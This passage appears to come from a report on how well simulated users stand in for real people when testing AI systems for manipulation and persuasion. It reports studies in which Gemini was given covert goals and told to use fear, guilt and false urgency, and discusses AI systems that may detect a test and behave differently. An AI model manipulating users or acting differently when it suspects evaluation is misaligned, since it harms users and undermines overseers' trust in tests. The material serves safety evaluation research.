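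Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's Sugarscape had about 20,000 lines of code, compared with 1,500 in Axelrod's model. Its simulated people search for food, trade, fight and reproduce. To dock the two models, Epstein and Axtell switched most of this off. They fixed everyone in place, filled every cell of the grid, restricted contact to the four nearest neighbours and added Axelrod's rule for cultural change. The team then compared the two programs in twelve set-ups with different grid sizes and numbers of features.

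In eleven of the twelve comparisons, the two models' results did not differ significantly. For example, with 100 villages, five features and fifteen possible values per feature, Axelrod's model left 20.0 regions on average and the modified Sugarscape left 21.3. With 400 villages, however, the averages were 16.25 and 9.23, a statistically significant difference.

The team traced the gap to a difference they had noticed earlier and judged too small to remove. Axelrod's program drew the next village at random every time, so one village could act several times before another acted at all. Sugarscape worked through a shuffled list, so every village acted once per round. Giving villages equal turns apparently made cultures converge further. When Axtell switched to random draws, the average rose to 14.8 and all twelve set-ups matched.

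Docking also let the researchers find out what Axelrod's result depended on by switching parts of Sugarscape back on. When the simulated people could move around, the number of regions fell from about 20 to 1.1, so lasting diversity in Axelrod's model required everyone to stay put. The exercise took Axelrod and Axtell about 60 hours. They had to meet to clear up ambiguities in the written description of Axelrod's model, even though the model was very simple.

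### What has to match

Axtell and colleagues distinguish three levels of equivalence:

- **Numerical identity:** the two simulators produce exactly the same numbers.
- **Distributional equivalence:** statistical tests cannot distinguish the two sets of results.
- **Relational equivalence:** the same relationships hold within each simulator's results, even if the numbers differ.

With 400 villages, the two programs at first had only relational equivalence. In both, the number of regions rose and then fell as the grid grew, which was the most surprising feature of Axelrod's results.

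Language models choose their words partly at random, so numerical identity can be expected only in steps that don't involve chance, such as counting the payments in stored transcripts. A developer who wants to know which of two versions of a system is more manipulative needs relational equivalence, which means that both simulators rank the same version as more manipulative, even if 20% of simulated people give in with one simulator and 60% with the other. A developer who wants to estimate how many people a system would mislead needs at least distributional equivalence, because 20% and 60% can't both be right. Distributional equivalence doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate, since both simulators could give 60% when the human figure is 10%.

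Elicitation tests need less agreement between simulators, because a manipulative reply counts even if only one simulated user provokes it. A second simulator is therefore useful mainly when the first has provoked no such reply.

*HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that work with a human partner, gives an example of relational without distributional equivalence. GPT-4.1 worked on 60 tasks with four different models simulating the partner. It did better with every simulated partner than it did alone, but its success rate ranged from 26.7% to 40.0% depending on which model played the partner.

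A simulator that ranks AI systems well may still not behave much like real people. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared six simulated users on 351 real work sessions. The one that came closest to a reference ranking of the AI systems, from a project called SimulatorArena, was not the one that behaved most like the real users. Favouritism can also distort rankings. When the researchers told a simulated user to excuse one system's errors and praise its work, the systems' ranks shifted, and none of three published methods for checking simulators detected the change.

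Distributional equivalence is also easy to claim on little evidence. A conventional statistical test assumes that two sets of results are the same unless the data show otherwise, which a small sample rarely does. Suppose a mark pays in 8 of 20 conversations when one model plays it and in 12 of 20 when another does. The difference would not be statistically significant, although the data are compatible with a true gap of up to about 50 percentage points. Axtell and colleagues noticed that this approach rewards modellers for running fewer simulations. They suggested that modellers should instead choose a tolerable difference and have to show that the real one is smaller.

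### Simulated and real shoppers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed the simulated customer in τ-Bench, a widely used test of AI customer service. In its retail tasks, an AI assistant exchanges, returns or cancels orders for the customer, who is played by a language model. The assistant succeeds only if the shop's database ends up exactly right and the customer has received all the information the task requires.

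The assistant was GPT-4o throughout. Over 115 tasks, it succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing only the customer changed the success rate by almost 9 percentage points. Part of this difference may exist because newer models had seen the tasks in training. A developer who changed simulators between two releases could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the assistant.

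These are shopping tasks in which nobody tries to change the customer's mind, so they can't show how much the choice of simulator would matter in a test for manipulation.

Seshadri and colleagues then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 participants in most groups. They had sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty, according to how many times out of five GPT-4o succeeded with a copy of itself as the customer. There were three tasks at each level, so the simulated success rate was 50% overall. The overall rate with American participants was 45.2%, but their rates at the individual levels differed from the simulated ones by 15.1 points on average. With Americans, the assistant succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded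 three times out of five.

Five runs are too few to measure difficulty well. An assistant with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs, so some of the "impossible" tasks would have looked easier on a rerun with the same simulator. Having so few runs can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, or the differences between groups of people who did the same tasks. The table compares participants aged 18 to 34. The middle column gives the average difference from the simulated success rates across the six levels.

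| Participants | Average difference from simulation (points) | Assistant's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant. The difference between the two American dialects was significant across all ages, and it was largest among people over 55, with success rates of 52.1% and 33.4%. A simulated customer with a single success rate can't match both groups. Simulated targets of manipulation would have the same problem if some groups are easier to manipulate than others.

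Giving the simulated customer a nationality did not reliably bring the results closer to those of real participants from that country. An Indian name and a home in Mumbai moved the results 7.9 points closer to those of Indian participants, but a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi moved them 8.6 points further from those of Kenyan participants.

The simulated and human conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the assistant alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. Real customers were more often at fault, for instance because they misunderstood something. A developer who used only simulated customers would learn little about how the assistant handles confused people.

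### Changing the simulated person in persuasion tests

When researchers have changed the model that simulates the person in persuasion tests, elicitation results have changed less than measurements. Kowal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the simulated person, who doubts a claim. GPT-4o, as the persuader, argued for the plainly harmful claims in 56% to 65% of cases when GPT-4o also played the doubter and 57% to 74% when Gemini did, depending on which model judged the messages. But these figures cover only the persuader's first message, before the simulated person has had much chance to influence the conversation.

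The choice of simulator can affect results more in longer elicitation tests, and ImpactBench uses only one simulator. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had five experts rate the realism of six candidate models, then chose Claude Sonnet 5 and used it to test every system. Editing how the simulated user typed changed the rate of detected failures by only 1.2 percentage points. That is reassuring about typing style, but a different model might also argue differently.

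Of the measurement tests, the comparison by Moore and colleagues is the closest to a docking. Each of six persuaders held 405 conversations with each of three simulators. The rank of the persuader that only repeated the claim depended on the simulator, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse against the belief-tracing simulator than against the two prompted ones. The three simulators therefore lack even relational equivalence, the level a ranking requires. The ranking of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's persuaders also changed when the laboratory trained the listener.

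One reason simulators disagree is that a simulated person may be easier to move in one direction than in the other. GPT-5 raised the belief of one of Moore and colleagues' prompted simulators that felons should regain the right to vote from 0.01 to 0.93. When the same simulator started at 0.99 and GPT-5 argued the opposite case, its belief didn't change at all. A persuader's score against this simulator therefore depends heavily on which side it argues.

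*Persuasion Propagation* (2026) reports a similar conflict, but its targets were AI agents rather than simulated people. Tactics such as citing an authority produced more lasting changes of stance in a GPT model and a Mistral model. A Llama model changed its stance most often when the persuader used no tactic. A tester who used only the Llama model would conclude that the tactics don't work.

Rankings can also change when the simulated person stays the same and the test changes. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran fifteen models on nine published tests, including MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, adapted to use the same simulated person and the same judge wherever a test needed one. Seven models came first in at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first in two and last in another. Among the eight tests with reliable scores, the average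 correlation between rankings was 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

Refusals lowered this agreement by about a quarter, because some capable models refused the manipulative tasks and scored zero on them. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that a model is unable to manipulate. When two simulators give similar results on one test, they may be measuring something narrower than persuasiveness.

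### Why ten simulators can share one mistake

Suppose several simulators estimate how far a chatbot shifts people's beliefs. Each estimate misses the true human value by an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two simulators have a correlation of ρ. The error variance of the average of *k* simulators is the sum of *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, divided by *k*²:

[*k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)ρσ²] / *k*² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*)

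If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging ten simulators reduces the variance from σ² to 0.1σ². If ρ = 0.8, it reduces the variance only to 0.82σ², about the same as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Adding more simulators hardly helps, because the variance can't fall below 0.8σ².

The simulators' agreement also makes the problem hard to see. Suppose σ is 10 points and ρ is 0.8. The ten estimates would then typically have a standard deviation of only 4.5 points. A tester who assumed they were independent would calculate a standard error of 1.4 points for their average, but the correct figure is 9.1. The formula also assumes that errors average out to zero over many questions. Simulated participants usually exaggerate effects, and averaging does not remove an exaggeration they all share.

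Studies of other tasks suggest that language models' errors are strongly correlated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three models from different companies forecast 568 events and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This measure overstates how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the same outcome, so even unrelated forecasts would have correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer. It found that they often do, especially when the models are more accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared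 with 90.5% for the best single model.

These studies concern facts and forecasts. None of them measures ρ for simulated people in a persuasion test, but the evidence on simulated people is consistent with them. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) reports on a task where participants list words that start with a given letter. Drawing each simulated participant from a randomly chosen model did not restore human variety, because the models used largely the same words. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers of the same AI assistant in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). The assistant succeeded with people 63.6% of the time and did better with most of the general-purpose models. The eight models that Chen and colleagues tested on Reddit arguments agreed with one another considerably more than with the people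 whose minds had changed.

Shared errors distort a ranking less if they affect every system equally. If all simulators double the effect of both versions of a chatbot, they still rank the more persuasive version first. But Chen and colleagues found a bias towards appeals to authority and away from emotional ones. That bias would favour some chatbots over others, so ten simulators could all produce the same wrong ranking.

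### Docking with a rule-based model

A more informative partner for a language model is a simulator whose errors have a different source. Mathematical models of opinion change are candidates, since their errors come from simplified assumptions, not from training text. One is the model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, in which people never entirely let go of their original opinion. For one person and one persuader, it becomes:

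*x*(*t* + 1) = *s*[*wc* + (1 − *w*)*x*(*t*)] + (1 − *s*)*x*(0)

Here *x*(*t*) is the person's opinion after *t* messages, *c* is the position the persuader argues for, *w* is the weight the person gives to the persuader, and *s* is the person's susceptibility, from 0 (immovable) to 1 (no attachment to the original opinion). For example, suppose a person with *s* = *w* = 0.5 starts at 20 on a 100-point scale. If the persuader always argues for 100, the person's opinion moves to 40 after one message and 45 after two, and levels off just below 47.

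Bounded-confidence models, which researchers including Guillaume Deffuant and Rainer Hegselmann developed around 2000, rest on a different assumption. People move towards another opinion only if it is already close enough to their own:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) + *μ*[*c* − *x*(*t*)] if |*c* − *x*(*t*)| ≤ *ε*; otherwise *x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*)

The threshold *ε* is the largest gap in opinion the person tolerates, and *μ* is the share of the gap they close. With *ε* = 30 and *μ* = 0.5, a persuader who argues for 100 has no effect on someone at 20, but one who argues for 45, then 60, 75, 90 and finally 100 moves the same person to about 88.

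In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, this gradual approach takes the person to 45 after five messages, slightly less than the blunt approach's 47. The two models therefore rank the persuaders in opposite orders. A tester can run both persuaders against a language-model simulator to see which order it produces, then try them on a small group of real people. The human experiment only has to show which persuader does better, so it needs fewer participants than accurately estimating either effect would.

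Neither the Friedkin–Johnsen rule nor the bounded-confidence rule reliably predicts how people change their opinions. Many of Moore and colleagues' participants moved sharply towards GPT-5's position and then drifted partly back. The Friedkin–Johnsen model with a constant persuader can't reproduce this, because it can only approach its final value steadily. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, almost half of those who opposed a position came to support it after talking to an AI system. A bounded-confidence model could reproduce that only with a wide threshold. If a language-model simulator disagrees with one of these rules, the rule may be wrong.

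Rule-based models also can't process text. They can represent how extreme a position is or how often someone hears it, but not whether a message flatters or frightens. A tester could have a language model translate each message into numbers, as Moore and colleagues do for their belief-tracing simulator, but this brings back some of the errors that docking was meant to expose, as would fitting *s* and *w* to a language model's output.

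If two simulators disagree, the result shouldn't be trusted until human data show which one is right. Agreement between a language model and a rule-based model is better evidence than agreement between ten language models, but it can't establish a result by itself, because both may leave out the same thing. For instance, the person in the equations above hears every message to the end, and so does the mark in MakeMePay. Two such simulators could agree closely about someone who would have hung up in real life.

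## The same AI tested on simulated and real people

The most direct way to check a simulator is to have the same AI system talk to both simulated and real people. Researchers have used this check to compare how much a chatbot changed people's minds (efficacy) and how often it used manipulative tactics (propensity). Both were much higher with simulated people than with real ones.

### A chatbot that persuaded only the simulations

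*From Synthetic to Human* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) tested chatbots that encourage sustainable behaviour on three groups of about 1,200 participants each. The first group was American adults. In the second, a language model played each of those adults, using traits taken from their answers in the study. In the third, the model played invented people that a program had assembled from lists of names, careers, hobbies and views on the climate.

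All three groups answered the same questions before and after the intervention. Some participants only read a fixed text. Others exchanged five rounds of messages with a chatbot. One version of the chatbot began by asking about their lives and what kept them from living more sustainably. The texts and chatbots asked participants to imagine their future selves, appealed to their morals, proposed concrete steps, or used whatever approach the language model chose.

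The table gives typical changes as a percentage of each scale's maximum. The figures come from an earlier version of the paper, *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025).

| Outcome | Real people | Simulations of them | Invented people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | +1.4 | +5.0 | +10.1 |
| Intention to act sustainably | +0.7 | +10.7 | +18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption | +1.7 | +13.9 | +24.6 |
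| Reported use of single-use plastic | +0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

In the last row, the simulated participants reported using far less plastic after the conversation than before it, while the real participants gave almost exactly the same answer both times. A conversation that ended a few minutes ago can't have changed how much plastic someone uses. Doudkin and colleagues suspect that the simulated participants were biased towards socially desirable answers. A safety tester who saw only the simulated results would have recorded a large change in behaviour.

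For the other three outcomes, simulations based on real participants overstated the human change less than invented people did, by a factor of 3.5 to 16 compared with 7 to 28. But the human changes are so close to zero that these factors are unstable, and a tester couldn't use them to correct the next study's results.

Among the real participants, attitudes before the conversation predicted attitudes afterwards almost completely. The chatbots did no better than the fixed text, with two small exceptions that could easily be chance, given how many outcomes the researchers tested. People were easier to persuade in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so a simulator that always reacts strongly would look accurate in those experiments but fail badly in this one.

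The study also shows a risk of using simulated people to choose between approaches. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers compared seven persuasion strategies in 15,000 simulated interactions and kept the four that worked best in simulation. None of the four had much effect on real people. The researchers didn't test the other three on real people, so they may have discarded a better one.

Across the four remaining strategies, the scores of real and simulated people after the intervention were negatively correlated, at −0.89 for belief in climate change and −0.91 for support for climate policies. Neither correlation is statistically significant, since each rests on only four points, and the strategies hardly differed in their effect on real people. The simulated ranking was no use for predicting the human one, but these results don't show that the worst strategy in simulation is the best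 in reality.

### Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation, rather than for fairly harmless persuasion such as encouraging people to use less plastic. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, personal finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

Participants first rated their view on a question, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public places, on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then read flip cards with arguments slanted towards one side. The others chatted for at least five rounds with Gemini, whose covert goal was to win them over to one side. For half of these participants, Gemini also had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other half, it had only the goal and instructions not to invent misinformation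 or deceive.

After giving their final view, participants made choices that seemed to have real consequences. They could sign a petition, donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra dollar on their investment plan, or trade their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. At the end, the researchers told them that the groups, funds and supplements did not exist.

The table shows how many of the participants who started on the opposite side switched to the one that Gemini or the cards favoured.

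| Subject | Flip cards | Gemini, given only a goal | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Gemini was clearly more effective than the cards on policy and finance. In finance, it also led more people to stake some of their extra bonus (62% of those who had talked to the manipulative version, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards). On policy, it made people more willing to sign a petition, but not significantly more willing to donate.

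On health, by contrast, Gemini did better than the cards at changing people's minds only when told to manipulate. When given only a goal, it was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on health may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. Participants rated the goal-only version 4.25 out of 5 for repetitiveness on health, compared with 3.22 on policy. The health cards may also explain part of the difference, because participants saw them as reviews from a focus group and found them unusually convincing.

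A simulated participant would have to become bored to reproduce this result, and the evidence suggests it might not. The persuader that only repeated its claim was among the most effective against Moore and colleagues' prompted simulators.

Results also differed between countries, mostly between India and either the UK or the US, where 22 of 24 comparisons were significant. Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. A simulator fitted to belief changes in one country could therefore be wrong about both beliefs and actions in another.

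### How often Gemini manipulated each kind of user

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check every reply Gemini gave in the policy experiments for eight manipulative cues. These were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, disparaging an outside group, casting doubt on the user's sources of information, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. They also had Gemini discuss policy with simulated participants and checked those conversations the same way.

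| Gemini's instructions | Replies with a cue, real people | Replies with a cue, simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Use manipulative tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the user decide | Not tested | 1.9% |

Gemini manipulated both real and simulated people more often when told to than when given only a goal. The instruction multiplied the rate of manipulative replies by 3.4 with real people and by 2.9 with simulated ones. But the rates themselves were higher in simulation, 2.1 times as high when Gemini was told to manipulate and 2.5 times as high when it had only a goal. The difference between the rates under the two sets of instructions was also larger, at about 42 percentage points compared with 22 for real people. A developer with a rule such as "no more than one manipulative reply in ten" would have passed the goal-only version on the human data and failed it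 on the simulated data.

The two versions of Gemini ranked in the same order with simulated people as with real people, which is encouraging, but this was an easy test. One version had explicit instructions to manipulate and the other did not, so almost any simulator would have ranked them correctly. Developers usually need to compare versions of a model that differ much less, and a simulator's errors could easily be larger than that difference.

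The simulated participants came in four kinds, which combined high or low expertise with high or low resistance. A participant with low expertise and low resistance, for example, tended to accept Gemini's advice because they lacked the information to question it. One with low expertise and high resistance challenged Gemini's suggestions rather than assuming it knew better. All four kinds took an interest in the arguments and asked follow-up questions. Real participants, who were paid for their time, could be less interested.

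Akbulut and colleagues think the higher rates are probably due to such differences in how real and simulated participants converse. But they also note that, because no people would read the simulated conversations, they could prompt Gemini to act more adversarially than was acceptable with human participants. If they did, part of the gap comes from the instructions rather than the simulated people. A clean comparison would require giving Gemini the same instructions with both groups.

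The judge also adds some uncertainty. It was right on 94.8% of a set of clear examples that outside experts had labelled. But it agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time on a set of difficult cases, which the researchers had selected because an earlier version of the judge had flagged them. On such cases, the experts agreed little with the judge (0.15) and no more than chance with laypeople (−0.05), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

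The judge flagged only 1.9% of replies when Gemini was just helping a simulated user decide, so it rarely mistakes ordinary advice for manipulation. It probably makes most of its mistakes on forceful arguments that may or may not count as manipulation. If simulated users provoke more of these arguments than real people do, the judge's mistakes could explain some of the measured gap.

The comparison also leaves out Gemini without a covert goal, the situation closest to ordinary use. Real participants talked only to versions that had a covert goal, so there is no figure from real people to compare with the 1.9%.

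### Why counting manipulative replies is not enough

Elicitation tests score the AI and not the simulated person, so they avoid the exaggerated changes of mind that Doudkin and colleagues found. But they can't show how many people a system would mislead, even if the simulated user behaves exactly like a real one. The clearest evidence comes from Akbulut and colleagues. On policy, the instruction to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative cues, but the share of people who switched sides rose only from 46% to 49%, not a significant difference. Participants were randomly assigned to a version of the AI, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain this result.

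The kind of cue may matter more than the number. When Gemini appealed to fear or guilt in a conversation, participants were less likely to change their beliefs. When it disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on the user's sources of information, they were more likely to. None of the cues was significantly associated with what participants did afterwards. An overall count weights all the cues equally. If an update made a chatbot appeal to fear less often and cast doubt on the news media slightly more often, its score would improve, but its influence on people might grow.

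These associations don't prove that fear and guilt backfire. Gemini may have used them when a participant was already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both the tactic and the unchanged belief. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by assigning tactics to conversations at random.

Elicitation results therefore support claims about process harm, the harm of the attempt itself. They don't measure outcome harm, because a system can use manipulative cues constantly without convincing anyone, or use few of them and convince many people. In the finance experiments, Gemini was not instructed to manipulate and still persuaded 62% of those who started on the other side. Some of that was probably honest persuasion, which rightly doesn't count as manipulation, but a developer worried about the effect on people's savings would still want to know about it.

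### How a simulated user changes what the AI does

An AI system's reply depends on the conversation so far, so a change in how users write can change how often the system manipulates. Its overall rate of manipulative replies is:

rate = Σₕ *P*(*h*) × *m*(*h*)

Here *h* is a situation that can arise in a conversation, *P*(*h*) is how often it arises, and *m*(*h*) is how often the system manipulates when it does. The tester wants to learn about *m*(*h*), which the system determines, but the user strongly affects *P*(*h*).

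Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system manipulates in 5% of its replies to users who are going along with it and in 40% of replies to users who have just objected. The overall rate would be 8.5% if real people objected in one message out of ten, and 22.5% if simulated people objected in every second message. A difference in how often users object could therefore produce a gap about as large as the one Akbulut and colleagues measured when Gemini had only a goal (8.8% and 22.3%), although they did not test this explanation.

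Simulated users can also make the measured rate too low if they are overly compliant, because the AI then doesn't need to manipulate them. If they never objected, the rate in this example would be 5%, and the test would miss the system's worst behaviour. Overly patient users give the AI more opportunities to manipulate them, since a real person might have left after the third message. Users who explain every doubt in full also give the AI more information to use in manipulating them.

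Language models have these traits when they play users, largely because their developers trained them to be helpful assistants. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o as the simulated user. When GPT-4o asked a question, such as who sang a certain song, and the assistant said it didn't know and suggested a different topic, GPT-4o kept to its own question only 71% of the time. When it asked a multiple-choice question and the assistant asked for the answer, GPT-4o slipped back into the assistant's role and tried to supply it in 61% of cases. It also almost never ended a conversation where a real user would have.

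A more capable model was not necessarily better at simulating a user. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini on three of the six measures, including both of these traps. Naous and colleagues suggest that models accept a change of topic out of sycophancy, which may also make simulated voters easy to persuade. If a simulated user drops a question as soon as the AI changes the subject, a manipulation test can't show whether the AI would have applied pressure if the user had persisted.

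Newer models still have this problem. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 real conversations between people and chatbots, covering 16 subjects from cybersecurity to mental health, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told to play "a human user", and 2,102 when given a persona made for the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes.

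The prompted simulators also gave much more positive feedback than real users and revealed more about their relationships, past and plans. Tailored personas made them reveal even more. These details matter when testing for manipulation because a system can use them to choose its tactics. A simulated user who mentions a recent divorce in the second message gives the system something to exploit that most real users would not.

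### How far better simulators close the gap

Training a model on what real users write removes some of these faults. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b, a fairly small model, on about 344,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT. Developers normally train a language model to write the assistant's side of such conversations, but the researchers trained this one to write the user's next message, given the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wanted. It also learned to produce a marker where the real user had stopped writing.

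UserLM-8b kept to its own question 95% of the time and tried to answer it for the assistant in only 6% of cases. An AI-text detector rated its messages 80% likely to be human-written on average, compared with 90% for real people's messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. Liu and colleagues also found it closest to real users overall, although some of their real conversations came from the collection it was trained on. In their tests, it still wrote too little, at 90 words per conversation, and missed differences between topics. For example, people express sadness much more often when writing songs than when choosing a brand name.

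As an assistant, GPT-4o scored 74.6% on a set of programming and mathematics problems when GPT-4o also simulated the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic. This is plausible, but they had no real people attempt the same problems. UserLM-8b also gave the assistant less of the necessary information (77% compared with 85%) and often added demands that weren't part of the task, so some of the assistant's failures may have happened because the simulated user was confusing in ways that people aren't.

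To compare simulated users with real ones, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine AI assistants for *SimulatorArena*. In each, a person worked with one assistant on a mathematics problem or a document such as a letter or blog post, and then rated it. GPT-4o then played users with the same tasks, and a language model rated the assistants in those conversations. The researchers grouped the ratings by assistant and type of task and calculated how well the human and simulated ratings agreed, with 1 meaning an identical order.

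| User | Words per message, mathematics | Agreement, mathematics | Words per message, documents | Agreement, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 90 | 0.61 | 124 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o with a user profile | 24 | 0.77 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Real people | 16 | – | 33 | – |

The difference came from the profiles, which described how a particular person wrote and behaved, such as how long their messages were, whether they asked for clarification and how they reacted to suggestions. A profile of this behaviour alone worked best for mathematics, but for documents the simulator also needed information about what the person wanted from the text.

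The simulator accounts for only part of the remaining disagreement. When the language model rated the real conversations, its agreement with the participants was 0.83 for mathematics and 0.89 for documents, so even a perfect simulated user would probably not have scored much higher. For mathematics, the profiles closed most of the gap to that level.

Dou and colleagues took each profile from a real conversation. To get the same improvement in a manipulation test, a tester would need conversations in which real people faced a manipulative AI, and profiles that describe how those people reacted to pressure. More detailed profiles aren't always better, because GPT-4o reproduced fewer of the interaction habits it had been given as the researchers added information. Their results also concern how well an assistant does its job, and a profile that improves ratings of a mathematics tutor may not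 make a simulated person's beliefs any more realistic. Pohl and colleagues found that demographic and personality details did not consistently make those beliefs more realistic.

A simulator for safety testing must also work with AI systems unlike those it learned from. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check this. In the study, 897 people shopped for clothes with an AI assistant, in 4,146 conversations. Without knowing which they had, some talked to a good assistant and others to a deliberately bad one, which misread their requests and went off on tangents. People reported more than twice as much frustration with the bad assistant.

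The researchers then gave simulators example conversations with only the good assistant and tested them on the bad one. One simulator saw the three most similar human conversations before each message, and another was fine-tuned on all of them. Both adapted roughly as people had, showing more frustration, asking for clarification more often and accepting fewer recommendations. A simulator with only a prompt largely failed to adapt and stayed "unnaturally polite and patient", in the words of Google's summary (Meshi and Goldman, 2026).

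Testers could use the same design for manipulation by fitting a simulator to people's conversations with an honest assistant, then checking whether it reacts as people do to a manipulative one. Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini two sets of instructions, which comes close to providing the data for this. However, a poor shopping assistant is a much cruder test than a skilled manipulator, because people notice that it is bad. A simulated user could learn to get annoyed at an incompetent assistant and still not become suspicious of one that flatters it.

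Meshi and colleagues also asked each shopper how they had felt at every step, then compared the answers with estimates based only on the transcript. A language model's estimates of satisfaction had a correlation of only 0.17 with what the shoppers reported, and human readers' estimates did no better, at 0.16. The model and the human readers agreed with each other much more, at 0.58, so a judge that matches human readers may share their mistakes about what the user felt. This suggests that manipulation tests need to ask people about their beliefs before and after the conversation, instead of inferring them from what people wrote.

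### Whether the AI under test recognises a simulated user

Even a simulated user who raises the right objections could distort a test if the AI system detected that it wasn't talking to a person. The text often contains enough information to tell. Meshi and colleagues trained a language model to distinguish human conversations from simulated ones, and it was right 99% of the time. A much simpler program that looked only at single words and pairs of words reached 92%. Even the fine-tuned simulators had telltale features, such as flawless grammar.

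The AI under test may not be able to use these clues. Without the special training, the same language model was right only 57% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Training on one simulator also didn't carry over well to another. The detector trained on conversations from the prompted simulator identified only 4% of those from the fine-tuned one. But the detector was a small model, and a larger one that has learned from many real conversations might do better without special training.

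An AI system that suspects a test might behave better than usual, so that the test understates the danger. It might also treat the conversation as fiction and manipulate more freely, because nobody can be hurt. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini manipulated simulated people more than real ones, which gives no sign that suspicion improved its behaviour. Suspicion could still have done so, because Gemini had instructions to win its users over and might have manipulated the simulated people even more if it had suspected nothing. xAI found that Grok 4.20 sometimes remarked that it might be in an evaluation, but this doesn't show how such suspicion changes a model's behaviour towards a user.

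Typing style alone may have little effect, since editing it hardly changed the results of ImpactBench. A stricter test could start from unfinished conversations with real people. A simulator would rewrite the person's last message without changing its content, and the tester would then collect many replies to both versions from the AI under test. If the AI was manipulative more often in its replies to one version, it would be reacting to style. If the rates were similar, the AI could still be recognising simulated users by what they say, such as a confession of loneliness that comes too early and fits the test too well.

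## Simulating preference shift over many conversations

A tester can measure a change of mind by asking the same question before and after a conversation. A preference shift is harder to measure, because what matters is the total change over many conversations, and each one may add too little to detect. The shift also changes what the person does next. Someone who has come to enjoy a companion chatbot opens it more often and confides in it more, which gives it more opportunities to influence them. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a survey in which people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for company four months later. After using them more, they tended to feel more isolated still.

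The tester also has to estimate what the person would have come to want without the system. A student who sees less of their old friends after a year of talking to a chatbot might have drifted away from them anyway.

### Forecasting the shift a recommender would cause

One method for making such estimates comes from research on recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts people see. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that before releasing a new recommender, developers forecast how it would change its users' preferences.

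The simulation represents a person's preferences as a list of numbers, *u*, and each item as a list of its features, *x*. The item's value to the person is the product *u*·*x*. For example, if someone's interest in politics is 0.2 and their interest in sport is 0.8, a purely political video is worth 0.2 to them.

A company's records show what the recommender offered and what each user chose, but not what the user wanted. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a neural network to predict choices in two stages. From a user's history, the network estimates how probable each possible set of preferences is. A fixed rule then turns preferences into choices, on the assumption that people usually, but not always, pick what they value most:

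*P*(choice) = Σᵤ *P*(choice | *u*, items on offer) × *P*(*u* | history)

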